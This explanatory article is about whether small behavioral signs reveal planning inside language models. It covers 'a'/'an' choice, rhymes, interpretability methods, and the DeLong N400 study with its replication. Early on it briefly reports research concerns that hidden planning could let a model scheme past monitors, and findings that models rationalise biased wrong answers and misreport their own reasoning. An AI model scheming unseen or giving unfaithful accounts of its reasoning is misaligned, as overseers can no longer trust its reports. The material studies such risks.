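# What small behavioral signs can show about planning inside language models

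## What counts as planning in a language model, and what is a behavioral sign of it?

In research on language models, planning means that a model represents a word before writing it and uses that representation to choose the words that lead up to it. It is not obvious that models do this, because systems such as ChatGPT and Claude produce text one piece at a time, and nothing in that procedure requires them to represent the end of a sentence before they reach it. Yet the text often looks prepared. "An" comes right before "accountant", the second line of a couplet leads smoothly to its rhyme, and an argument ends at the answer hinted at in the question. A behavioral sign is a feature of the output, like these, that researchers take as evidence about the process that produced it.

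Much of the supervision of AI systems consists of reading what they write, which would miss a plan that is never written down. *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes explicit planning, where the plan is part of the output, from implicit planning, where it exists only in the model's internal activity. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) raises the concern that implicit planning could let a model scheme, meaning pursue a secret goal, without alerting its monitors. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) adds that behavioral tests alone may undercount implicit planning. Asking the model doesn't help much either. In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Claude said it had added 36 and 59 by carrying the one, but the researchers' tools showed one internal path estimating the rough size of the sum and another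 computing its last digit.

The planning in these experiments mostly concerns the choice of an article ("a" or "an") or a rhyme, which is very different from scheming. Hanna and Ameisen use only simple tasks because the models they examine, which have up to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), struggle with anything more complex.

### How a model writes a sentence

A language model is a neural network that takes text and returns a probability for every possible next token. A token is a word or part of a word. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) uses the example "So long and thanks for", after which a network might give 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". To write, a program picks one of these tokens, adds it to the text and runs the network again. After "all" is added, the probability of "the" rises to 0.77. The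 program can pick by sampling, which draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so "all" comes up 44% of the time, or by greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token.

The choice between greedy decoding and sampling matters when looking for plans. Greedy decoding always produces the same text from the same prompt, so a poem's first line determines its last word even if the model represents nothing beyond the next token. A predictable ending is therefore not a sign of a plan. Under sampling, the noun is not yet determined when the model writes "an", and a plan can make one noun much more likely but cannot guarantee it.

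Each token starts as a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes through a stack of layers. Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, has 26 layers. Each layer revises the vector, and the vector at one token position after one layer is called a hidden state. The hidden states form a grid, with a column for each token and a row for each layer, and the network computes its next-token probabilities from the top of the last column. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes the two main components. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers process information within a single position, and attention layers move information between positions. In a model that writes from left to right, attention lets a position draw on the hidden states of earlier tokens but not later ones.

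This design allows a model to plan. At the line break in the middle of a couplet, the model could compute something about the word "sing" that every position in the second line could then use. But the design makes it just as easy to rhyme without a plan. Near the end of the second line, attention can retrieve the sound of the first line's last word, and the model can choose a rhyme then, producing a couplet that may look the same as a planned one.

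### Three signs

Article agreement is the smallest of these signs. English speakers choose between "a" and "an" by the first sound of the next word, so a model that continues "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an" has produced the form that suits "accountant" before producing the noun itself. The model may have selected "accountant" internally before it produced "an". Or "an" may have been a likely continuation in its own right, which then ruled out "bookkeeper" and left "accountant" as the natural choice.

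With rhyme setup, the evidence is spread over several words. Maar and colleagues gave Gemma2 9B, another of Google's open models, the first line of a couplet. The line ended in "wing", and the model continued with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". The phrase "where true joy will" needs a verb, and "sing" fits it in both sense and sound. The model may have written the phrase in order to reach "sing", or it may have written a phrase that many verbs could finish and then chosen one that rhymed.

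Early commitment appears in arguments and explanations. Commitment is the point after which only one outcome remains possible, because of either the words already written or an internal state. Turpin and colleagues biased models toward wrong answers and found that the models often wrote step-by-step reasoning to support them. Maar and colleagues read this as planning, because the suggested answer must be active before the reasoning begins and then shapes the reasoning. Anthropic similarly found that when Claude received a hint about the answer to a hard calculation, it sometimes worked backward to intermediate steps that would produce that answer. Here the target was already in the prompt, unlike a rhyme, which the model has to find for itself.

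### Forward planning, backward planning and improvisation

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways a model could write a rhyming couplet. It could improvise, choosing one word at a time and looking for a rhyme only at the final position, or it could plan, settling on the rhyme word first and choosing the words before it to lead there. Improvisation is the natural guess for a model trained to predict the next token, and Lindsey and colleagues expected it of Claude 3.5 Haiku before their rhyme experiments suggested that it plans.

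Hanna and Ameisen count a model as planning only if it plans both forward and backward. In forward planning, the model internally represents a later word or concept, and this representation causes the model to produce it. They require the word to be at least two tokens ahead, since otherwise ordinary next-token prediction would qualify. In backward planning, the model uses the same representation to choose words that lead up to the later word and make it fit.

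Their own example shows how a model can plan forward without planning backward. A model continues "The capital of Texas" with "is" and then "Austin". It may well represent Austin as early as the word "Texas", and deleting that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" two tokens later. That would be forward planning. But the model would most likely have written "is" anyway, because it can predict "is" without knowing the capital's name. The representation of Austin didn't affect the choice of "is", so there was no backward planning. Because "is" suits Austin and Houston equally well, researchers keep returning to articles and rhymes, where a different later word would call for different earlier words.

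Researchers define planning in language models differently. Maar and colleagues define forward planning as the creation of an early representation that encodes properties of a later word. They call planning successful only if the representation helps produce that word and the words in between make it more likely. Nainani and colleagues require that suppressing the early representation change the very next token, change at least one token between it and the target, and remove the target from the output. This is a strict test of influence, but it does not show whether the original words in between were preparing for the target, because an intervention can change those words even if they were not. Hanna and Ameisen do ask whether the words in between prepare for the target. Two groups could therefore reasonably disagree about whether the same model plans.

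Behind the word "planning", then, stand four claims of rising strength, here for the accountant sentence:

1. The output is sensitive to what comes later: "an" appears before "accountant" and "a" before "bookkeeper".
2. Information about "accountant" is present in a hidden state before the model writes the noun.
3. That information causes the noun. Change it, and the model writes something other than "accountant".
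4. That information also shapes the words in between. Change it, and "an" gives way to "a".

A behavioral sign is direct evidence only of the output's sensitivity, and any claim about the inside of the model is an inference. Finding information about future tokens in the model's hidden states does not establish planning either. Hanna and Ameisen give the examples of a model that always outputs the same token and one that counts 0, 2, 4, 6. Anyone with access to the hidden states could probably predict many tokens ahead, but neither task requires a plan.

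### What the experiments on hidden states can test

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read information from a model's hidden states. Ma and Rui trained theirs on 1,000 couplets to predict the second rhyme word from the hidden state at the line break, on average eight tokens before the model wrote it. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. The hidden state at the line break may have picked up the sound of the first line through attention without any later computation using it, and a sufficiently flexible probe can score well by memorizing its training labels. Ma and Rui therefore use only the term "planning-compatible representation" when a probe does substantially better at one position than at others.

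Features show in more detail what a hidden state contains. Lindsey and colleagues regard single neurons as hard to interpret because many have several unrelated functions, so they use a second network that represents the model's activity with a much larger set of units, most of them inactive at any moment. Such a network can be a sparse autoencoder or a transcoder. The transcoders that Hanna and Ameisen use take the input $h$ of an MLP layer, compute a sparse vector $z = f(W_{enc}h + b_{enc})$, and approximate the layer's output as $W_{dec}z + b_{dec}$. Each entry of $z$ is a feature, and ideally it responds to one recognizable concept. Researchers label it by looking at the texts that activate it most and the tokens it makes more likely. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from their feature diagrams for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they treat each diagram as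 a hypothesis to check on the original model.

One way to check is ablation, in which the experimenter removes a feature, usually by setting it to zero, and lets the model continue. If "accountant" disappears from the output, the feature helped cause it. If "an" also changes to "a", the feature influenced the earlier word too. Hanna and Ameisen also run the reverse test, raising features to five times their usual strength where the model had chosen the wrong article. They repeat both interventions on randomly chosen features as a control, because a large enough disturbance can spoil a model's output whatever the feature represents.

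Steering adds a vector to a hidden state. To build the vector, Maar and colleagues average the hidden states at the end of lines that rhyme with "pain", subtract the average for lines that rhyme with "sick", and multiply the difference by 1.5. Adding the result at a single position should push the next line away from rhyming with "sick" and toward rhyming with "pain". When they steered the couplet about the bird's wing toward words in "-ight", the second line became "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". The change in the last word is evidence that something at the end of the first line influences the rhyme. The words before it also changed, from "where true joy will" to "bathed in a golden", and this is the evidence that bears on backward planning.

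Activation patching replaces a hidden state in one run of a model with the hidden state from another run. In an example from *PatchLens* (2026), the model first reads "The Eiffel Tower is in", which leads to "Paris", and then "The Colosseum is in", which leads to "Rome". On a third run it reads the Colosseum sentence again, but the experimenter overwrites the hidden state at one layer and position with the one from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer moves toward "Paris", that hidden state was enough to carry the difference. If nothing changes, the relevant information was elsewhere. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists other names for the technique, including causal tracing and interchange intervention. Ma and Rui use it to define a "causally active planning site", which is a position and layer where swapping in the hidden state from a couplet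 with a different rhyme substantially redirects the output toward that rhyme. This shows that the hidden state at that site is a cause of the later word, but a separate measurement is needed to tell whether the model chose the words in between to suit it.

Interventions can also mislead. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes an illusion that can arise when an experimenter patches only one direction of a hidden state from one prompt into another, instead of the whole vector. The direction may combine a part that differs between the two prompts but has no effect on the output with an unrelated part that does affect the output. Patching this direction changes the text, even though the model was not using it to represent the concept being studied.

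Nainani and colleagues use a "can't say" category for results that would otherwise count as planning. Some results go there because suppressing a feature produced nonsense, which may mean only that the intervention broke the model. Others go there because the later word already appears in the prompt, so its early representation could be a trace of the prompt. A hinted answer also appears in the prompt, so its early representation is ambiguous for the same reason.

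## What does choosing "an" over "a" imply about the next word?

Choosing "an" implies that the next word begins with a vowel sound, and very little else. Kim and Lee (2026), in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, call that word the trigger and point out that the rule follows sound rather than spelling, so English has "an hour" but "a university". The trigger is often not the noun. In "an old kite", the article fits "old", and a writer who had settled on "kite" a paragraph earlier would still write "an". The article can therefore provide evidence about planning only through the first sound of the next word.

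### The probability of "an" is a sum

Here is an invented example. After "Someone who handles financial records is", a model continues with an article and one of three nouns: "accountant" with probability 0.40, "bookkeeper" with 0.35 and "clerk" with 0.25. Only "accountant" takes "an", so "an" has probability 0.40 and "a" has 0.35 + 0.25 = 0.60. In general, for a text so far $c$ and the set $V$ of words that begin with a vowel sound,

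$$P(\text{an} \mid c) = \sum_{w \in V} P(\text{an}, w \mid c).$$

The marginal probability of "an" is the sum of the probabilities of all the ways the text could go on that start with "an". Karan and Du (2025) write every next-token probability in this form in *Reasoning with Sampling*.

The sum can be large even when each term is small. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that the text so far is "For breakfast she had", and that "egg", "omelette", "apple" and "orange" each have probability 0.15, while a dozen consonant-initial foods share the remaining 0.40. "An" then has probability 0.60, so greedy decoding selects it. The article will probably fit the next word, but no food was a clear favorite, so a model can get "an" right without selecting any one word.

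The model also doesn't have to calculate the probability of "an" by adding up the probabilities of the nouns that could follow. *How Generative Models Generate* (2026) gives the standard training loss as a sum with one term per token, and the term for the article depends only on the probability that the model gave to the article. If "an" follows descriptions like this one 40% of the time in the training text, the network can learn the 0.40 directly from the wording of the description, without using a list of nouns. It might also keep such a list. The addition formula describes how the probabilities are related, and many different computations would give the same number.

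Training discourages a model from settling on the likeliest noun and choosing the article to match. Suppose "an" comes next in 40% of cases and "a" in 60%, but the model settles on "accountant" as the likeliest noun and gives "an" a probability of 0.95. Its average loss at the article (the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the article that actually came) would be about 1.82. A model that gave "an" a probability of 0.40 would have a loss of about 0.67. Training only to predict text therefore favors learning the combined probability of all the nouns that take "an", whether or not the network also represents "accountant" internally.

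Adjectives further weaken the link between article and noun. Suppose that one time in five the model puts an adjective before the noun, choosing "experienced" or "qualified" with equal probability whichever noun follows. The probability of "an" rises only from 0.40 to 0.42, but "an" no longer guarantees "accountant". The probability of "accountant" after "an" is now about 0.86, because "an experienced bookkeeper" and "an experienced clerk" are also possible. If a model was heading for "bookkeeper" but happened to write "an", it can still get there by adding an adjective such as "experienced".

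### The noun adapts to the article

If we again leave out adjectives, then once the model has written "an", the probability of each noun is its share of the remaining probability: $P(w \mid c, \text{an}) = P(\text{an}, w \mid c) / P(\text{an} \mid c)$. The probability of "accountant" rises from 0.40 to 1. If the model has written "a" instead, "accountant" drops to 0, "bookkeeper" rises to about 0.58 and "clerk" rises to about 0.42.

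A reader who sees "an accountant" cannot tell whether the model chose the noun or the article first, because any model with decent English will make the two match in either case.

Hanna and Ameisen measured this adaptation by supplying the article themselves. They used Qwen-3, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and prompts that describe a profession or an object. When the article suited the intended noun, models above 4 billion parameters produced that noun more than 80% of the time. When the article was wrong for it, the models usually produced a different noun, and even the best produced the intended one only 30% to 40% of the time.

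In the other cases, the model wrote the intended noun even though it clashed with the article before it. Hanna and Ameisen take this as a hint that the model's goal was strong enough to override the grammar. It is better evidence of planning than a matching article and noun, because the article can't have led the model to the noun. But a model that gives little weight to agreement would also write the mismatched noun, and it could have chosen that noun as easily after the article as before it.

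### Two generators with the same output

In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) calls the general difficulty of inferring a process from behavior "behavioral underdetermination." An animal that turns left at a junction may have compared two paths, followed a habit or applied a local rule, and the turn looks the same in each case. A short proof makes this point precise for programs that write text.

Take a generator that plans first. It draws a hidden plan $z$ with probability $P(z)$, and then writes a text $y$ with probability $P(y \mid z)$. *Deep Latent-Variable Models for Text Generation* (2022) describes real systems built this way, in which a random hidden variable plays the part of the plan. A reader sees only the text, which has probability

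$$P(y) = \sum_z P(z)\,P(y \mid z).$$

The chain rule of probability holds for any joint distribution, as *How Generative Models Generate* notes, so we can also write this one as a product of next-token probabilities, $P(y) = \prod_t P(y_t \mid y_{<t})$, where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. A second generator that has no plan and samples one token at a time from these probabilities therefore produces every text with the same probability as the first.

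A planner can also imitate any left-to-right sampler by drawing a complete sentence from the same distribution, keeping it hidden and then copying it out. So every generator of one type has a counterpart of the other type with the same output distribution, and no statistic computed from their outputs can tell the two apart, regardless of the number of samples.

In the accountant example, a noun-first generator picks "accountant" 40% of the time and puts "an" in front of it. A left-to-right generator writes "an" 40% of the time and always follows it with "accountant". The noun-first generator picks "bookkeeper" 35% of the time. The left-to-right generator writes "a" 60% of the time and follows it with "bookkeeper" in 35/60 of those cases, so it also produces "bookkeeper" 35% of the time.

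The proof has limits. It shows that a left-to-right sampler with the right probabilities exists, and says nothing about how hard those probabilities are to compute. At each step they are an average over all the plans that still fit the text:

$$P(y_t \mid y_{<t}) = \sum_z P(z \mid y_{<t})\,P(y_t \mid y_{<t}, z).$$

The average is trivial to compute over three nouns. For a long proof or an intricate poem, a network of limited size might be unable to compute it correctly without representing the plans in some form. Preparing for something that difficult could therefore be evidence of planning, but the argument would need an assumption about what the network can compute by other means. Choosing between "a" and "an" is too easy to support this argument.

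The proof also concerns complete texts, each sampled from the beginning. An experimenter who can return to an earlier point in a text and regenerate the rest can learn more. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes a game of twenty questions in which a chatbot "thinks of" an object and answers yes or no. When the player gives up, the chatbot names an object that fits all its answers. But if the player regenerates that last reply, the chatbot sometimes names a different object that also fits. If it had chosen one object at the start and kept it, it would name the same object every time.

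Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, turned this into a theorem and a test. Suppose that an agent's replies depend only on the visible conversation, and that two secret words still fit it. Then some guess requires a different reply for each word. The agent's reply probabilities are the same whichever word is supposedly the secret, so they cannot be right for both. In the test, the researchers stopped a game of hangman partway and split it into branches. In one branch they asked for the secret word, and in each of the others they asked whether the secret was a particular word that also fit. Standard chat models failed regardless of size, while agents with a private memory could stay consistent. The two generators differ here because of the extra assumption that a plan, once drawn, persists from branch to branch.

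Shkolnikov (2026) explains in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* that the tokens so far fix the internal state of a standard model, and chance enters only when the program picks the next token. In a hundred runs of the accountant prompt, the hidden states at "is" are therefore identical, so the model cannot have privately drawn "accountant" in some runs and "bookkeeper" in others. If both nouns turn up under ordinary sampling, the output alone shows that the model had not committed exclusively to either of them before the article. It may still have represented both nouns at "is", with different strengths, and used both to set the odds of the article.

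### Where the outputs come apart

The equivalence depends on sampling in proportion to the probabilities and fails under greedy decoding. A left-to-right generator writes "a" because its summed probability is 0.60, compared with 0.40 for "an". It then chooses "bookkeeper", at about 0.58, over "clerk", at about 0.42, which gives "a bookkeeper". A generator that chooses the most likely noun first writes "an accountant".

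This is a known problem in machine translation. The tutorial *Neural Machine Translation and Sequence-to-sequence Models* (2017) notes that sampling one token at a time reproduces the model's distribution exactly, while greedy search can miss the most probable sentence. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives a four-token example. The greedy sequence has a probability of 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.048, and taking the second-best token at the second step leads to a more probable sequence.

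Low-temperature sampling lies between ordinary sampling and greedy decoding. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) describes it as sharpening each next-token distribution separately. A temperature of 1 leaves the distribution unchanged, and a temperature near 0 amounts to greedy decoding. At 0.5, the program squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 1. The left-to-right generator therefore squares the combined 0.60 for "a", giving 0.36 against 0.16 for "an" before rescaling. A noun-first generator at the same temperature squares 0.35 and 0.25 separately, which gives only 0.185 for the two "a" nouns together. Karan and Du describe the contrast as an exponent of sums against a sum of exponents.

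| Procedure | an accountant | a bookkeeper | a clerk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left to right, ordinary sampling | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Noun first, ordinary sampling | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Left to right, temperature 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.23 |
| Noun first, temperature 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| Left to right, greedy | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Noun first, likeliest noun | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Behavior can therefore distinguish at least these particular procedures. The test is harder to apply to a real model because the experimenter has to supply the noun probabilities. The model's own probability for "an accountant" is its probability for "an" times its probability for "accountant" after "an", so greedy decoding necessarily picks the article with the higher summed probability. The experimenter needs a separate estimate of which noun the model favors, perhaps from a prompt that calls for no article, such as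 "Job title:". If that prompt gives the nouns probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, and the model then greedily writes "an accountant" in the full sentence, its article has followed the most likely noun rather than the sum.

That inference assumes that the model's preferences are the same in both prompts, which may well be false, and that training hasn't sharpened them. Karan and Du discuss the view that reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards good answers, mostly makes likely texts more likely. If such training cubed the probability of each whole sentence and rescaled the results, "an" would rise from 0.40 to about 0.52. Greedy decoding would then write "an accountant" through plain next-token prediction, with no commitment to a noun. Many prompts can't be used to tell the two procedures apart at all. If "accountant" had a probability of 0.90, for example, both would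 write "an accountant".

### What correct articles show

Suppose a model has never seen the sentences in a test, some of which call for "a" and others for "an", and it gets both kinds right well above chance. It computes the article from the hidden states at and before the last word of the prompt, so those states must carry information about the first sound of the next word. That information could be a representation of "accountant", a representation of several candidate nouns, or only a learned tendency toward "an" for descriptions of this kind.

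One simpler explanation is that models memorize which article goes with which word. Kim and Lee tested this with a version of the wug test, a 1958 experiment in which people inflected made-up words such as "wug". They made 500 artificial tokens, which did not exist during training, so no model could have memorized an article for them. Each token had an embedding (the vector with which a token enters the network) that resembled those of real words. Kim and Lee varied each embedding along the direction that best separates vowel-initial from consonant-initial words. They then put the token into a Chinese sentence for the model to translate, and measured the probabilities of "a" and "an" after "I saw". As the token moved toward the vowel side, all three models they tested shifted from "a" toward "an".

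The experiment shows that models apply the rule to new words, but the Chinese sentence already contains the noun. Kim and Lee use other methods to examine whether a model that must find the noun itself does so before writing the article.

A correct "an" is much stronger evidence of planning than a correct "a", because "a" is far more common. Hanna and Ameisen's test set has 458 descriptions, of which 353 call for "a" and 105 for "an". A program that always wrote "a" would score 77%, so they report the two articles separately. A model that ignored the meaning of the prompt and wrote "an" 20% of the time would be right in 20% of the "an" cases and 80% of the "a" cases. A model that always fit the article to the intended noun would be five times as likely to write a correct "an", but only 1.25 times as likely to write a correct "a".

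The same imbalance can hide information that a model has. If a description raises the probability of "an" from 0.10 to 0.40, the model plainly has some information about the next word, but greedy decoding will still write "a". Recording the two probabilities, rather than only the chosen article, would reveal the change.

### What wrong articles show

An unexpected article may still be correct. A researcher who expects "accountant" will mark "a" as wrong, but the model may be about to write "a bookkeeper". The researcher can judge the article only after the model finishes the phrase. If the model writes "a accountant", it has produced the expected noun with the wrong article.

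Hanna and Ameisen test a cleaner case, in which arithmetic allows only one right answer. Their prompts describe some animals leaving a group, such as "At first there were 2 cats. Then, 1 went away. Now, there", and the model has to continue with "is" or "are" and a number. The smallest models wrote "are" even when the answer was 1. When the researchers supplied the verb, these models almost always gave the right number, even after the wrong verb, producing phrases like "there are 1 dog". The models could work out the number but did not use it to choose the verb.

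The error "there are 1 dog" does not show why the model chose the wrong verb. The hidden states at "there" may have already encoded the number without affecting the verb, or the model may have computed the number only after writing the verb.

The larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, chose the verb correctly but were also the ones misled by a wrong verb. When given "is" before an answer that should have been more than 1, they tended to write "1". A model that respects agreement will fit the verb to a number it already has, or the number to a verb it already has, so its correct sentences are harder to interpret than the small models' mistakes.

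## Do readers anticipate the sound of the next word, and did the finding replicate?

Psychologists have used "a" and "an" to study prediction in people, and their experiments avoid one problem that arises with language models. A model writes its own article and can then choose a noun to match. In the experiments with people, the experimenter chooses the article, shows it on a screen, and records the reader's brain activity before the noun appears, so the noun cannot have influenced the response.

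DeLong, Urbach and Kutas (2005), in *Probabilistic word pre-activation during language comprehension inferred from electrical brain activity*, reported that readers' brains respond differently to an article ("a" or "an") that doesn't suit the noun they expect. This finding became some of the best-known evidence that people predict the sounds of upcoming words. Nieuwland, Politzer-Ahles and colleagues (2018), in *Large-scale replication study reveals a limit on probabilistic prediction in language comprehension*, repeated the experiment with ten times as many readers. They estimated an effect about a quarter of the original size, which they could not distinguish from zero.

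### Why the article seemed ideal

Electrodes on the scalp can record small voltage changes as a person reads. One of these, the N400, is a negative shift that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word appears and is smaller when the word is easier to process in context. Its size is closely related to the word's cloze probability, the share of people who continue a sentence fragment with that word. DeLong and colleagues give the example "The day was breezy so the boy went outside to fly". In their survey, 86% of people continued with "a", and when "a" was included, 89% continued with "kite". Earlier studies had found a correlation of about -0.9 between the cloze probability of nouns and the size of the N400.

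Readers may show a small N400 at "kite" because they activated information about the word before it appeared, which psychologists call pre-activation. Or they may show it because "kite" is easy to fit into a sentence about a breezy day once they have seen it. We would expect the same brain response in either case, so a small N400 does not show that readers predicted the word.

"A" and "an" have the same meaning, so neither should be harder to fit into the sentence. "A" is shorter and more common, which might make it easier to read, but that advantage would be the same in every sentence. DeLong and colleagues therefore used each article-noun pair in two sentences, as the more likely continuation of one and the less likely continuation of the other. If "an" produces a larger N400 where people expect "kite" than where they expect "airplane", its length and frequency can't explain the difference.

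### The 2005 experiment

DeLong and colleagues wrote 80 sentence openings and gave each a likely and an unlikely continuation, such as "a kite" and "an airplane". Each of 32 readers saw every opening once, with one of its two continuations. All the sentences were grammatical and made sense, so an unlikely article gave readers no reason to expect something odd. The words appeared one at a time, two per second, while 26 electrodes recorded the readers' brain activity.

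The researchers then sorted the articles into ten bins by cloze probability, from 0–10% up to 90–100%. For each bin they averaged the voltage between 200 and 500 milliseconds after the article, first within each reader and then across readers. They then correlated the ten average voltages with the ten average cloze probabilities, and did the same for the nouns.

At the electrode on the top of the head, the correlation was 0.68 for articles and 0.79 for nouns. DeLong and colleagues print both values with a minus sign, but either way, likelier words produced a smaller N400. The highest correlation for articles at any electrode was 0.72, from which they calculated that cloze probability accounted for up to 52% of the variance in the response.

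DeLong and colleagues reasoned that if readers responded only to the length or frequency of the articles, every "a" would produce a similar response. If readers predicted a word only when the context made it nearly certain, they would show one response to the expected article and another to everything else. No difference at all would be "a sharp blow" to the theory that people predict words. The correlation suggested a graded response, so DeLong and colleagues concluded that readers pre-activate specific words, including their first sounds, in proportion to how likely the words are. By 2018, other publications had cited the paper 766 times, according to Nieuwland and colleagues.

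### What ten averages can hide

The experiment produced up to 2,560 responses to articles (32 readers times 80 sentences), which the analysis reduced to ten averages. The 52% figure describes the variance among those averages, so it gives little information about how strongly cloze probability affects a single response.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the voltage rises by 1.25 microvolts as cloze probability goes from 0 to 100%, and that unrelated brain activity adds noise with a standard deviation of 10 microvolts. If the 2,560 responses are spread evenly over the ten bins, the correlation across single responses is only about 0.04. Averaging the 256 responses in each bin reduces the noise to 10/√256, or about 0.6 microvolts, so the correlation across the ten averages is about 0.5, even though the effect of cloze probability is the same.

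A correlation based on ten points is also imprecise. Nieuwland and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 0.09 to 0.92 for the correlation of 0.68, so the data were compatible with anything from almost no relationship to a nearly perfect one. With ten points, a correlation must exceed about 0.63 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Any significant result from this method will therefore look strong, even if the true relationship is weak.

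The bins also varied widely in size. The lowest held 37.5% of the data (roughly 960 responses) and the highest only about 4% (roughly 100). With the noise in the example above, the average for the highest bin would be about three times as noisy as the average for the lowest, but the correlation weighted them equally. The highest bin is also at one end of the line, where a chance deviation changes the slope most.

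Nieuwland and colleagues also object that the analysis treated readers as a fixed factor, so it did not account for the chance involved in who took part. Suppose some people have a larger N400 at unlikely articles, others have a smaller one, and these differences cancel out across the population. They will rarely cancel out exactly in a group of 32. If each person reads enough sentences, the ten averages will closely follow the slope that remains in that group, and the correlation will be significant, even though another group might show the opposite slope.

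A linear mixed-effects model deals with this by analyzing the single responses and letting the slope vary. In simplified form, the voltage $y$ for reader $s$ and sentence $i$ at cloze probability $c$ is

$$y = (\beta_0 + a_s + a_i) + (\beta_1 + b_s + b_i)\,c + \varepsilon.$$

Here $\beta_1$ is the average effect of cloze probability, $b_s$ and $b_i$ are how much the effect for a particular reader and sentence differs from that average, and $\varepsilon$ is the remaining noise. If the effect varies a lot between readers or sentences, the estimate of $\beta_1$ becomes less certain.

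Binning can also hide a real effect. When Nieuwland and colleagues used the ten-bin method on nouns, whose effect nobody disputes, they got significant correlations in only six of their nine laboratories. When they analyzed single responses instead, they found the effect in all nine.

### Earlier attempts to find the effect again

The 2005 paper reported only the analysis that gave a significant result. According to Nieuwland and colleagues, DeLong's doctoral thesis contains a second analysis of the same data, which treated cloze probability as a category rather than a continuous scale and found no significant effect at the article. They also count at least three other data sets in which DeLong and colleagues found no significant correlation.

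In 2013 Martin and colleagues reported an article effect in native speakers of English but not in people reading English as a second language. They did not test whether the effect was graded. Ito, Martin and Nieuwland then tried twice to reproduce the result in native speakers. Nieuwland and colleagues do not describe either attempt as finding a reliable effect, while the original laboratory later called the first result null and the second marginal. DeLong, Urbach and Kutas published a critical commentary, and Ito, Martin and Nieuwland replied in *Why the A/AN prediction effect may be hard to replicate* (2017).

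None of these studies was a direct replication of the 2005 study. Ito and colleagues followed the 2013 study, which used a different design and analysis, so their failed attempts did not settle whether the 2005 result would replicate.

### Nine laboratories and 334 readers

Nieuwland and colleagues obtained the 80 original sentences from DeLong and colleagues, adapted them to British English and ran the experiment in nine British laboratories. They tested 356 people and kept 334 after removing those with too few usable recordings. Each laboratory had at least 32 readers, so each sample was at least as large as the original study's. They also measured cloze probability again with British students and got similar values. The median for articles was 29%, compared with 31% in 2005.

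The replication team preregistered two analyses, publishing the plans in advance so that they could not choose a method based on its result. One analysis copied the ten-bin method. With it, no laboratory found that the N400 at the central and rear electrodes became significantly smaller as the article became more likely. In most laboratories the N400 became larger instead, and in two of them this opposite effect was significant.

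The second analysis used a mixed-effects model on the individual responses from all nine laboratories. Going from 0 to 100% cloze probability changed the voltage at the noun by 2.22 microvolts (95% confidence interval 1.76 to 2.69). At the article, the change was 0.29 microvolts (95% interval -0.08 to 0.67), which is not significant because the interval includes zero. The interval also excludes the 1.25 microvolts that Nieuwland and colleagues estimated from the graphs in the 2005 paper.

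The experiment therefore gives much stronger evidence against the original size of the effect than against its existence. The Bayes factors compare how well the data are predicted by a correlation of zero and by one like that reported in 2005. At the top of the head, the article data were 77 times more probable under a correlation of zero, but this does not rule out a small effect, because the comparison was with a large one. For the nouns, the data were 10,725 times more probable under a correlation like the original. In a separate Bayesian analysis, the most likely size of the article effect was 0.31 microvolts, and the probability that it was above zero was around 80% or 90%, depending on the settings.

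Vasishth (2017), in *Nieuwland et al replication attempts of DeLong at al. 2005*, reanalyzed the data for the articles "a" and "an" soon after they became public and suggested that it "may be difficult to claim that this is a replication failure". The claim of failure is well supported if it means that the large effect from 2005 did not appear again, but not if it means that there is no effect.

Some of the small positive estimate of 0.29 microvolts could be noise rather than a response to the article. Nieuwland and colleagues ran the same analysis on the voltage from 500 to 100 milliseconds before the article appeared, when the sentence was identical whichever article followed. The analysis still gave an apparent effect of 0.16 microvolts, with an interval from -0.07 to 0.39.

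British readers might also have ignored the difference between "a" and "an", which would make the experiment useless. To test this, the researchers had the same people read 80 short sentences such as "David found a/an apple", some with the wrong article. In every laboratory, a noun after the wrong article produced a larger P600, a positive shift that starts about 500 milliseconds after a word and often follows grammatical errors. This shows that the readers noticed violations of the rule. But the P600 came after the noun had appeared, so it does not show that they use the rule to anticipate a noun.

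### What 32 readers could have detected

In the 2018 study, which had 334 readers, the confidence interval extends about 0.37 microvolts on each side of the estimate. If the interval's width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of readers, it would extend about 1.2 microvolts on each side in an experiment of the original size, with 32 readers. Only an estimate larger than that would be significant.

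If the true effect is 0.29 microvolts, such an experiment would find a significant effect in the right direction only about 7% of the time, and any such result would overstate the effect at least fourfold. An estimate of 1.25 microvolts is about what we would expect from a small study that got a significant result by luck. The 2005 paper used a different analysis, so this doesn't prove that it happened there, but it shows that a small real effect can lead to a large published estimate. Detecting an effect of 0.29 microvolts 80% of the time would take about 1,100 readers.

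### Fillers, baselines and the original data

DeLong and colleagues replied that the replication differed from their experiment in important ways. Their readers had also seen filler sentences, which the 2005 paper did not mention. They argued that, because of the fillers, their readers had no special reason to guess at nouns. If every sentence in an experiment contains an article followed by a noun, readers might notice the pattern and start predicting on purpose. Nieuwland and colleagues had not known about the fillers. They answered that, by that reasoning, leaving them out should have made prediction more likely in their own experiment. This answers the criticism well, but it does not show what effect the fillers had.

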